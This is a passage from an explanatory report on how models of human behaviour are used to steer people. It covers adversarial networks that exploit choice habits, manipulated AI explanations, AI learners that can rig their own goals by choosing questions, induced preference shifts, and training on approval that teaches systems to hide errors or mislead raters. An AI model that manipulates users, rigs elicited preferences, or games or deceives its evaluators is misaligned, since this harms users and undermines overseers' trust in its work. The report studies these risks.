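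This example assumes the errors are independent and no page has any real effect, so actual searches may go better. But a search for the most effective page tends to favour unusual ones, and Oh and Gobet caution that nobody has tested whether these models extrapolate to conditions with more extreme outcomes than any in Psych-101. An assistant that searches for the presentation least likely to confuse its user faces the same problem.

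Poor predictions about new pages only partly prevent manipulation. A seller can test the most promising pages on real customers, keep those that work, and add the results to the training data. Planning a month of messages to one customer in advance is harder, because the model has to predict each response from its own earlier predictions, and Centaur did badly when it had to continue from its own choices. Developers who train chatbots on simulated users have the same problem.

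## Do better models of people make it easier to steer them?

A better model helps, but less than one might expect. In the experiments so far, a roughly accurate model was enough to shift many people's choices, while simulations suggest that using a model of the wrong kind of decision-maker has little effect. Yet the winner of an open competition to steer people used no fitted model. In most of the experiments, researchers fit a model to people's behaviour, search for the inputs that steer the model best, and try those inputs on people.

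### Training an adversary on a model of people

Amir Dezfouli, who led the 2019 work on networks that learned people's habit of switching after a win, later used similar networks to steer people's choices. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) had people make 100 choices between two squares on a screen. After each choice, people saw a smiling face if they had won a cent and a sad face if they had won nothing. Before each choice, a program put a reward on the left square, the right one, both or neither. Its goal was to get the person to choose one square, the target, as often as possible. Over the whole game it had to put exactly 25 rewards on each square, so it couldn't simply pay people for choosing the target.

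Dezfouli and colleagues built this program in two stages. They first trained a small recurrent network, the learner model, on records of 484 people who had played the game without an adversary. The learner model condenses a player's past choices and winnings into a few numbers, from which it predicts the next choice. They then trained a second network, the adversary, by reinforcement learning. On each turn, the adversary receives the learner model's numbers and places the rewards. It scores a point whenever the learner model picks the target. This training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far more than they could have run with real people.

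Finally, 157 new people played against the adversary online. The learner model now tracked each person's choices and passed the adversary an up-to-date summary, instead of making choices itself. People chose the target square 70 percent of the time, although both squares carried the same number of rewards. In simulated games, the learner model had chosen it 76.4 percent of the time.

The simulated games also show the adversary using tactics that nobody programmed. In one game, it rewarded the target every turn at first and then only occasionally, which hardly changed the player's choices and saved rewards for later. Once the player had settled on the target, the adversary put rewards on the other square, where the player wouldn't find them. Another simulated player tended to return to the target after trying the other square and winning nothing. The adversary placed a reward on the other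 square right after each of these attempts, when the player was unlikely to look there again.

An adversary's tactics work much less well on players who learn differently from the ones it was trained against. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each option pays and mostly picks the better one. This adversary got Q-learners to choose the target 73.4 percent of the time, but reached only 58.1 percent against the learner model trained on people. The original adversary, trained for people, reached only 55.2 percent against Q-learners. No real people played these mismatched games, but the results suggest that having the right model accounted for about 18 of the 26 percentage points by which the original adversary beat chance.

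### Attention and trust

Another of their experiments used an adversary that received no information about the individual player. People had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in a tenth of the 350 trials. The adversary could only change the order of the symbols. It trained on a model of 770 people who had seen the symbols in random order.

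The 139 people who saw the adversary's order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for a random order. When the order was random, people had become more careless about the rare symbol as the task went on, so the adversary moved more of the rare symbols towards the end. It didn't put them all there, probably because a cluster would have made people more alert. A model of the average person was enough to cause extra mistakes, though only about two per person.

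In a third experiment, Dezfouli and colleagues used a single learner model for two goals. The task was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and can send some to a trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends, and the trustee returns as much of it as they like. People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. The learner model was trained on the games of 232 people whose trustee had made random repayments. One adversary was trained to earn as much as possible, and another to leave both players with equal earnings.

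The selfish adversary repaid generously at first, which encouraged people to invest, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than the random trustee or the fair adversary. The fair adversary left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than the other two.

Fairness also required some steering. An investor who sends 4 units keeps 16, while the trustee gets 12 at most, so no repayment can make the two equal. The fair adversary responded to such low investments with large early repayments, which encouraged people to send more. The two adversaries differed only in the reward Dezfouli and colleagues used to train them. This supports the earlier argument that a model of people can be used for or against them, depending on the objective.

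### The Choice Engineering Competition

The game with two squares is also the task in the Choice Engineering Competition, which Dan and Loewenstein announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). They wanted to know whether quantitative models of choice steer people better than psychological rules of thumb. Entrants designed schedules for placing the 25 rewards on each square. In the static track they fixed the schedule in advance, and in the dynamic track they submitted a program that could respond to the player's choices. Each entrant had to say whether a quantitative model or qualitative principles had guided the design.

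Before the competition, Dan and Loewenstein estimated how much a correct model would help by simulating a player who follows Q-learning. They compared three designers. The first knew the player used Q-learning. The second wrongly assumed the player followed CATIE, a model that combines several habits, such as repeating the last choice and following trends. The third had no model and put the target's rewards at the start and the other square's at the end.

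| Designer's approach | Target choices, static schedule | Target choices, dynamic schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model | 64% | 70% |
| Wrong model | 53% | 52% |
| Rule of thumb | 55% | none |

The correct model beat the rule of thumb by 9 points with a static schedule, but the wrong model did slightly worse than the rule of thumb.

Accounts of the competition's results seem contradictory at first. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) conclude in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that quantitative models were the most successful approach. According to Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the best schedule used CATIE and did significantly better than schedules based on Q-learning or intuition alone. But Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) report in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* that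 their hand-designed algorithm beat every other entry, with people choosing the target 69.8 percent of the time.

The two papers appear to cover different tracks, which the organizers judged separately. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues won with a dynamic program. They describe a 2023 preprint on the competition as an account of the static track, and the organizers' 2025 paper appears to be the published version of that preprint. A quantitative model therefore won the static track, while the designers of the best dynamic entry relied on a qualitative idea about psychology.

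CATIE's lead in the static track was also small. In *Behind RaCaS*, one of the winners of the dynamic track reports that their best static schedule, designed by intuition, reached about 64 percent and was not significantly different from the winning one. The margins that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report imply that the static winner reached about 65 percent. CATIE may therefore have clearly beaten the intuitive schedules as a group but barely beaten the best of them. It is also partly a psychological theory, since it quantifies habits that psychologists had already described.

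### Steering people with a pattern

The winning dynamic algorithm was RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick"). Its designers got the idea from colleagues who tried early schedules and kept saying they had figured out the logic. The designers guessed that people enjoy finding a pattern and will stay with an option to see the pattern continue.

At the start, RaCaS rewards every second choice of the target. Later it rewards every third, then every fourth, then every fifth, so an attentive player keeps discovering the next step. If the player tries the other square, the pattern pauses until they return to the target. RaCaS places rewards on the other square mainly when the target is also about to give a reward, and leaves the rest until the end of the game.

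People who played against RaCaS won about 25 of the 50 rewards, no more than if they had chosen at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly won 28 on average, and the others won 24.6. The difference is only about three cents, but people were trying to win as much as they could, and following the pattern didn't help them.

RaCaS achieved almost the same result as Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary, 69.8 percent compared with 70 percent. Both could respond to each player's choices, and both teams recruited participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. But the studies were separate and recruited different people, so they can't show that the two methods are equally good. The comparison still suggests that the learned model had no large advantage over a well-chosen idea. However, part of RaCaS's lead over the static schedules may come from its ability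 to respond to the player. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulation, that ability added 6 points for a designer with the correct model.

### Altering explanations with a cruder model

A fairly crude model can be enough to steer people. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) studied people who made decisions with help from an AI system. In one task, participants read a short profile with details such as age, education and occupation, and judged whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. They also saw the system's answer and an explanation that scored how strongly each detail counted for or against it. The other tasks were to predict whether a defendant would reoffend and to detect bias or toxic language in a text.

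Li and Yin used the decisions of 272 people to train one small network per task to predict participants' answers. The predictions were right 65 to 79 percent of the time, depending on the task, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. They then replaced the real explanations with random scores, which they adjusted step by step to raise the predicted chance of a target answer. The scores still had to favour the system's answer overall, so that the explanation wouldn't openly contradict it. The method works without access to the AI system whose answers the scores supposedly explain.

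In the first test, Li and Yin tried to make people's decisions less fair. For the income task, the target answer was "high" for every man and "low" for every woman, and the other tasks had similar targets based on race or political leaning. Li and Yin measured how much participants' error rates differed between the two groups, such as men and women, counting false positives and false negatives separately. In three of the four tasks, people who saw the altered explanations decided significantly less fairly on one of these measures than people who saw real ones. In the fourth, on toxic language, the difference was only marginally significant.

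A second test used the same models to help people. The target was an answer combining the AI system's prediction with an independent human judgement, because such combinations were usually more accurate than either alone. The altered explanations significantly improved people's accuracy in the same three tasks. They made no significant difference for toxic language, possibly because people were already right more than 80 percent of the time.

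Participants in both tests rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the real ones. This suggests they didn't notice anything wrong, although each participant saw only one kind of explanation and so couldn't compare the two. The helpful explanations were as false as the harmful ones, because neither kind described how the system had reached its answer. Both would count as manipulation on the view that manipulation is hidden influence.

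Li and Yin didn't test how their models' accuracy affects the results, but the four tasks allow a rough comparison. The least accurate model, for spotting bias in texts, was right 65 percent of the time and produced significant effects in both tests, while the model for toxic language was right 76 percent of the time and produced none. This doesn't show that accuracy is unimportant, because the tasks differ in other ways too. But to adjust an explanation, a model only has to predict whether raising a score makes the target answer more or less likely. Likewise, the seller in the earlier example needed only the sign of the bias $b$.

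### Learning to influence people from recordings

An AI system can learn to influence people from recordings in which nobody does so successfully. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) used a simple version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players cook and deliver soup. They recorded 25 games between pairs of people and trained an agent on the recordings alone. They then changed the scoring so that a soup counted double if the agent's human partner delivered it.

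The agent learned to leave a plate on the counter near its partner, who would then put down an onion and serve the soup. This sequence appears nowhere in the recordings, but in some games a player put down a plate they had picked up by mistake, and in others a player picked up a plate that happened to be close by. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored data without further practice, can combine such fragments. When ten people played with the trained agents, this agent scored higher than agents that imitated the recorded players.

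Hong and colleagues also tested whether a better model of the partner helps. In this version, soups made only from tomatoes counted double. One agent used a separate network to summarize the partner's strategy from the recent course of the game. A second received the same history but had no separate model of strategy, and a third received only the current state. The first agent scored noticeably higher than the second, and both did much better than the third. The first agent blocked its partner's way to the onions only while the partner seemed to be heading there.

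The agents' cooking skills don't explain these differences. When Hong and colleagues paired them with a scripted partner that always fetched onions, the agents all scored about the same. The experiment is therefore direct evidence that a better model of a person makes that person easier to influence. But it involved only ten people in a simple cooperative game, and Hong and colleagues leave open whether the method works in more realistic settings, such as dialogue.

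### Why exploits work less well on people

A tactic that exploits a model's weaknesses usually works less well on people than on the model. One reason is that the search for a tactic tends to pick out the model's errors, as in the example of the 100 sales pages. None of the 484 people in Dezfouli and colleagues' training data had played against an adversary, so the learner model had to extrapolate. The researchers kept the network small to limit this problem, and they suggest retraining the model on the new data when a design fails with people. Another possible reason is that the people who supplied the training data differed from those who later faced the adversary.

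Their simulations with Q-learning suggest that an exploit trained against a good enough model can work almost as well on the real learner. They trained a learner model on games played by 1,000 simulated Q-learners, then trained an adversary against that model. The adversary got the model to choose the target 73.8 percent of the time and actual Q-learners 73.4 percent. The loss was less than half a point, compared with 6.4 points for people.

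Exploits that use images can lose much more than this. Small changes to the pixels of a photo can make an image-recognition network label a bear as a truck, while people still see a bear. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested whether such changes affect people at all. They showed participants two altered copies of a photo, such as one of an omelette, and asked which looked more like a cat. One copy had changes that push networks towards "cat", and the other had changes that push them towards another label.

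When images were changed by at most 2 brightness levels out of 256, people chose the copy favored by the networks 52 percent of the time. A network that wasn't used to create the images chose it 85.3 percent of the time. People's rate was reliably above chance, but only by 2 percentage points, compared with about 35 for the network.

Veerabadran and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Some participants weren't paying attention. People also learn from much richer experience than a collection of photos, use their eyes for many purposes besides naming objects, and see a scene as separate objects in three dimensions. The visual cortex has many feedback connections, which common image networks lack. Networks that share some of these features are harder to fool.

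### What a more accurate model adds

How much an image exploit weakens when it is used on people depends on the network used to find it. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared four versions of one network: a standard version and three that had also been trained on deliberately altered images, which teaches a network to resist small changes, as people do. For each version, they searched for changes to photos that would make the network classify them as a different kind of animal. Then they showed people each altered photo for a fifth of a second and asked which of nine kinds of animal they saw.

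The photo changes that Gaziv and colleagues found with the standard network had almost no effect on people. With changes from the most effective of the other versions, about 90 percent of people's answers no longer matched the original photo. When the researchers chose an animal in advance, people reported seeing it about 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance. These changes were larger than the ones this network had learned to resist, but random changes of the same size don't affect what people see. Changes still had to be about twice as strong to affect people as to affect another network of the same type.

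Of these studies, this one comes closest to a controlled test of what a better model adds, because its four versions differed only in how much training they had against altered images. More of this training didn't always help, since the version trained to resist the largest changes matched people no better than the most effective version, and the changes it made to images affected people less. None of the versions had trained on people's answers in such experiments. The successful ones worked because they reacted to altered images somewhat as people do.

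A model used for steering therefore has to be accurate about the inputs that the search will reach. Modest overall accuracy may be enough if the model correctly predicts which changes make the target choice more likely. The same may or may not hold for a chatbot that tries to persuade someone in conversation.

A learned model also makes steering easier to automate. The designers of RaCaS needed an insight into what people enjoy, and refined their algorithm by repeatedly testing it on colleagues. Dezfouli and colleagues used one general method for three quite different tasks, and training produced the tactics for each. Veerabadran and colleagues similarly argue that even a weak effect of altered images on each viewer could matter if a system can produce the images automatically and show them to millions of people. Systems that use models of bias to protect people can be automated in the same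 way.

The size of such effects outside the laboratory is hard to estimate, because people in these experiments had at most a few dollars at stake and little reason to be suspicious. RaCaS had an effect of 1.16 standard deviations, which is large by the usual statistical standard. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues contrast this with a meta-analysis that put the average effect of published nudges at only 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But some simple interventions have large effects in ordinary life without any model of the people they target, as automatic pension enrolment did.

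## Can a system that learns from people's answers influence those answers?

Yes, and under some designs it scores better by doing so. In the experiments above, programs steered people because researchers rewarded the programs when people made a particular choice. A value-learning system isn't rewarded for a particular choice, but if people's answers set its goal, some answers will give it an easier goal than others. If the system also picks its own questions, it may be able to get the answers that make its goal easier. Developers increasingly let language models choose the questions. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), for example, trains models to choose questions that reveal what someone wants.

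### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. Becoming a banker is easy and earns a reward of 10 if that is the child's goal. Becoming a doctor is harder and earns 1 if that is the goal. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask, and will ask the mother if they want the highest reward.

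In their formal version, a learner acts and observes for a fixed number of steps, which produces a history $h$. The learning process then gives each candidate reward function $R$ a probability $P(R \mid h)$. Averaging the candidates with these probabilities gives an expected reward function $e(h)$. The process is unriggable if the sum

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, e(h)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$ (every way the learner might act), and if this also holds from any later point in the interaction. Otherwise the process is riggable. The child's process is riggable because the sum is the banker's reward function if the child asks the mother and the doctor's if the child asks the father.

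Being uninfluenceable is a stronger condition. It requires a rule $P(R \mid \mu)$ that assigns goals to possible environments $\mu$, such that

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

The right goal is then a fact about the world that the learner's actions can reveal but can't change. If the parents always agree, the child's learning process is uninfluenceable, because either parent's answer reveals the same fact.

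A process can also be unriggable but still influenceable. Suppose each parent is equally likely to say either career, whatever the other says. Each goal has a probability of one half whichever parent the child asks, so the child can't make banking more likely. But when the parents disagree, the goal depends on whom the child asks rather than on any fact about the world.

This leaves room for a different kind of tampering. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess. A coin toss will decide which colour it plays, and its goal will be for that colour to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it earns its reward when its opponent wins. "White wins" and "Black wins" remain equally likely goals, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the goals.

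Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove a partial converse, that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly defined over a larger set of environments, with the same expected reward function after every history and therefore the same optimal behaviour. Being uninfluenceable prevents a learner from changing its goal, but the goal can still be strange. For the parents who answer independently, one version sets the goal to 1.5 times the banker's reward minus 0.5 times the doctor's when both parents would say "banker", so the child gains by failing as a doctor. The theorem also covers the chess agent, so some uninfluenceable process would make it lose on purpose too.

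### Choosing an action that is worse under every goal

A riggable learner may accept a guaranteed loss to get an easier goal. Suppose the child loses 1 unit of reward by asking the mother, whichever career is the goal.

| | Reward if the goal is banker | Reward if the goal is doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better under both goals. But the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", so the child compares 9 for asking the mother with 1 for asking the father, and asks the mother.

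Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable learner that maximizes its expected reward never makes a choice like this. But for any riggable process, the rewards can be reassigned in some way that leads the learner to make one.

They also trained simple agents on a small grid. Each agent could walk to either parent, to some money or to a stethoscope, and lost 0.1 points per step. One agent had information that both parents would say "doctor", and it learned never to ask them. Its learning process treated both goals as equally likely until it asked, so the agent went straight to the money, and that process gave it a score of 4.9. Its score under the goal that both parents would have named was −0.1. An agent that used its existing information about the mother's answer fetched the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

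### A leading question

The following example is invented for this report. Half of a service's users want X, which is worth 10 to them, and half want Y, which is worth 4 to them. Getting the wrong one is worth nothing. The service can ask a neutral question, which everyone answers truthfully, or a leading one, which makes 80 percent of the people who want Y say they want X.

With the neutral question, everyone gets what they want, and average satisfaction is $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 4 = 7$. With the leading question, 90 percent of users say X and 10 percent say Y. If the service treats people's answers as what they want, it counts 10 for everyone who says X and gets it, so its score is $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 4 = 9.4$. Real average satisfaction falls to 5.4, because four fifths of the people who want Y get X.

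Now suppose the service treats the answer only as evidence of what the user already wanted, and interprets it using the same model of how people answer. After the leading question, someone who says X wants X with probability $0.5/0.9$, or about 56 percent. Delivering X is still the best response, but its expected value is only about 5.56. Someone who says Y certainly wants Y, which is worth 4. On average, the leading question is worth $0.9 \times 5.56 + 0.1 \times 4 = 5.4$, so the service asks the neutral one.

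| | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Service's score if the answer defines the goal | 7 | 9.4 |
| Service's score if the answer is evidence | 7 | 5.4 |
| Users' real satisfaction | 7 | 5.4 |

Both designs need to predict how people respond to a leading question. If a share $p$ of the people who want Y give in to it, the question is worth $7+3p$ to a service whose goal the answer defines, and $7-2p$ to one that treats the answer as evidence. An accurate model of people's errors therefore helps the first service rig the answers and helps the second avoid rigging them. The second service can choose the right question even with a rough estimate. If it estimates $p$ at 0.2 when it is really 0.8, it values the leading question at 6.6, which is still less than 7.

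Treating answers as evidence, however, requires someone to specify in advance what fact the answers are evidence of. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, which is a problem for developers who want to be able to correct a system's goal later. They suggest a counterfactual fix, in which the goal is whatever the person would have said if the system had followed some default policy.

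The service also needs to know which of its questions is neutral. If two questions get different answers, the service can't tell from the difference alone which question is distorting them. Similarly, Biechy and colleagues proved that observing a user's choices may not be enough to tell whether the user is biased, or unbiased but in different circumstances.

### Language models as questioners

A question can mislead even if the user answers it truthfully. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) describes a shopping assistant that recommends one of two pairs of headphones. Pair B is more comfortable, pair A is better in another respect, and both have the same battery life. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A user who cares mostly about A's strength may still truthfully answer "comfort", and the assistant then recommends B.

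Li tested this with simulated users. A language model, GPT-6 Sol, wrote one question in each of 40 cases, and a separate system with no information about which product had a sponsor made the recommendation. The recommender chose the sponsored product 40 percent of the time after neutral questions. When Li told the model to ask about the sponsored product's advantage and leave out its rival's, the rate rose to 70 percent. Simulated users got a worse choice in 12 cases and a better one in none. Nothing changed when Li told the model only that the platform would benefit from one product and asked it to stay helpful.

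Li repeated the test with a recommender that used Bayes' rule to update on the answers, and the effect was the same size, so the recommender's reasoning wasn't at fault. Treating answers as evidence therefore removes a learner's own reason to ask leading questions, but doesn't protect the learner when someone else chooses them. An auditor who compared only the answers and recommendations could also miss the problem. In a sample of 20 conversations with one-sided questions, a language model judge rated every recommendation consistent with the user's answer. It detected the problem only when it assessed whether the question had covered the relevant trade-off.

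Answers can also be distorted without a sponsor. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) had a chatbot classify people's survey answers and ask them to confirm its reading. This led to more false positives, probably because people tend to say yes. The paper suggests showing the chatbot's reading as the default in a list of options instead, but this may replace one bias with another, since defaults also affect what people choose.

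Even a conversation without a persuasive aim can change people's answers. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people spoke with a language model and gave their opinion on a scale from −5 ("not far enough") to 5 ("too far"). Compared with the opinions of people who had no such conversation, a model arguing for "not far enough" moved opinions 0.96 points in that direction, and a model arguing for "too far" moved them 0.38 points the other way. A non-directive model moved them 0.37 points towards "not far enough", a shift about as large as the one produced by the model arguing for "too far". People may not notice such effects. Respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) rated their AI interviewer as impartial, but those ratings don't measure its effect on their answers.

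These experiments show that a language model's questions can shape people's answers. None of them trained a model to seek answers that would make its goal easier, so they don't show that models learn to ask leading questions for that purpose.

### When people's wants really change

In the leading-question example, the people who say X still want Y, but influence can change more than what people say. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), a chatbot posing as a police interviewer asked people misleading questions about a video, which affected what they remembered. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), some of the 200 participants talked through a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the others read a fixed AI-written response. The conversations temporarily shifted the values people reported towards a personal focus.

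An induced preference shift is a change in what a person wants that is caused by the system serving them. A better model of people's answers can't settle whether the system should serve the person as they were before the change or as they are after it, because they may be sincere both times. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this question.

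They extend the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which a system's actions change the state of the world and earn rewards. In their version, an action $a$ can change both the state of the world $s$ and the person's state of mind $\theta$:

$$P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Each state of mind $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, which also scores what the system does while the person is in another state of mind. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under all the reward functions the person could come to have.

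In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories. He scores each step −100 if it shows him one and 10 if it doesn't. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores those steps 100 and −100 instead. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's scores as he gives them will convert him, because showing him conspiracy theories for three steps earns $-100+100+100=100$, while leaving him alone earns 30.

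Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might use instead of ignoring the change, and find a weakness in each.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they give higher scores |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores any earlier objections to the change |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old wants, or make the person unhappy by pursuing them |
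| Natural shifts reward | The person's as it would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that development, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how it develops | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the next step only | Still rewards influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
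| Privileged reward | That of one state of mind, which the designer considers correct | Requires a value judgement, and can still lead the person away from that state |
| ParetoUD | That of every state of mind the person could reach | Often permits only inaction |

A system can't influence a person's initial wants, because it can't change the past, but serving those wants can still harm the person. Carroll and colleagues give an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it. A system that serves his initial wants pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he is. Uninfluenceable learning has the same limit. When a system learns what someone wanted at the start, it can't alter its goal, but it may still change the person while pursuing it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*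 (2026) argues that as society changes, systems tied strongly to people's past preferences will become increasingly misaligned.

Carroll and colleagues classify methods that correct for cognitive biases, such as the one by Evans and colleagues, under "privileged reward". Calling the smoker's daily cigarette a mistake means deciding that the self who wants to quit has more authority than the self who wants to smoke. That judgement doesn't come from the data, though most people would probably accept it.

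Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, tries to avoid such judgements. A policy qualifies only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have, and if no other policy scores higher under one of those functions without scoring lower under another. This allows influence that all of the person's possible selves would accept. Bob's present self rejects any exposure to conspiracy theories, so the system must do nothing.

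A better formula alone would not solve the problem. In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. If it does, she becomes energized and is glad of the nudges, even those she gets when she is tired. The states, actions and rewards are the same as Bob's, yet many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. No objective that depends only on this mathematical structure can do both. Carroll and colleagues accept that the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different, but doubt that designers could capture everything relevant in practice.

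### The case for some influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that influence on preferences is "neither bad nor avoidable". People often form a preference while answering a question about it, so asking the question can influence the preference. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. If someone had no view before the question, their answer isn't evidence of what they wanted earlier. A designer could have the system learn what the person would say after some standard procedure, but would then have to choose the procedure.

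Influence of this kind can be welcome. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, which affects what terrain the boots can safely handle. Asking which depth they prefer is useless until someone explains what it is. In a study with 25 people shopping for an imaginary sweater, nobody could answer all ten questions about its features without seeing examples or an explanation. People stated a preference 85 percent of the time after asking for examples and 75 percent of the time after asking for an explanation.

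Current models aren't very good at giving this help. Saracay and colleagues built a test in which simulated shoppers learn what they want during a conversation and then pick from five recommendations. None of the five leading models tested got more than 56 percent of shoppers to the right item in any product category. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 94.3 percent of the time when it had the shopper's full preferences in advance, but only 27.6 percent after five turns of conversation.

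But the test can't show whether a model's influence is harmful, because each simulated shopper has a fixed target item that the conversation can only help them discover. The sweater study counted any preference as a success and didn't check whether other examples would have led the same person to a different one. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) found that people sometimes answer questions they don't feel strongly about. It recommends letting them mark an answer as "not sure" and revise it after seeing concrete examples. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a dialogue with a language model to help people reflect on their values before a system learns from them.

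Kanwal and Tran would limit influence instead of banning it, and they criticize ParetoUD because it would often recommend doing nothing. Their system maximizes an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to limits on how it may change them. One limit is on how much the person would regret what happened, judged by their final preferences. This limit alone would allow the system to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because he would have no regrets afterward. Kanwal and Tran therefore add other limits, including a requirement that the person's values, as they change, stay grounded in evidence and protected from manipulation.

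Limits like these depend on how a change came about, which Bob's and Diana's reward functions leave out. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly argues that systems should follow legitimate changes in people's moral preferences, such as those that come from careful deliberation, and may need to ignore others. To tell which changes are legitimate, a system needs a model of how people reason and err.

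## Does training on human approval teach AI systems to exploit raters' mistakes?

Yes, it can, even if nobody gives the system a bias model. A rater's approval depends on how good an answer is and on any mistake the rater makes in judging it, so training on approval rewards both good answers and overrated ones. If a hesitant correct answer deserves 6 points and gets 6, while a confident wrong one deserves 3 and gets 7, training favours the wrong one. Feedback gaming means earning approval by exploiting raters' errors instead of doing the task well.

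Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and carries out the plan whose predicted video people rate best. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a fake picture. The system can predict that picture correctly only if its calculations somehow account for the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask how to train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

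The obvious method is to train the reporter on people's answers about simple plans they fully understand. But two different kinds of reporter would do equally well. A "direct translator" puts the system's own information into words. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. They disagree only when the video would fool people. The direct translator then answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. If the people who label the training data make a mistake, the human simulator fits the data better, because it copies the mistake.

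This is a thought experiment, and Christiano and colleagues leave open which reporter would result from training. But it shows how training a system to match people's answers could by itself give it a model of humans that its developers never intended.

### Raters who see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same problem mathematically. In its model, raters see only part of what a system does, form a belief about the rest, and choose, with some random noise, the result they believe is better. Let $G$ be the true value of what the system did and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the value the rater expects after seeing part of it. Standard training on human feedback maximizes the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$.

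Lang and colleagues define two ways that training on human approval can go wrong, both relative to the truly best policy. In deceptive inflation, raters overestimate the system's work by more on average, and the work looks better to them. In overjustification, raters underestimate the work by less on average, but the work itself is worse. They prove that if the same events always look the same to the rater, and training favours another policy over the truly best one, the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

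In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages. The following values are invented. A failed installation is worth −3 if the user sees the error message and −5 if the assistant hides it, because the user then doesn't know that anything needs fixing. When the log is empty, the rater assigns probability $p$ to a hidden failure and $1-p$ to the assistant never having tried, which is worth 0. The rater therefore values an empty log at $-5p$. If $p$ is below 0.6, this is better than the −3 for a visible error, and training teaches the assistant to hide its errors.

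Distrustful raters cause the opposite problem. In another example, the log normally shows nothing when an installation succeeds, so a sceptical rater concludes that the assistant did nothing. Training then favours printing a long log to prove that the installation succeeded, even though the rater would rather not read it.

Giving the learning algorithm a model of the rater can help. Lang and colleagues gave it the rater's exact beliefs in four versions of these examples, and it found the best policy in three, while ordinary training found it in none. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the ratings didn't contain enough information to determine what the user wanted.

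### Tests with real evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on feedback makes wrong answers more convincing to real people. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes each to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

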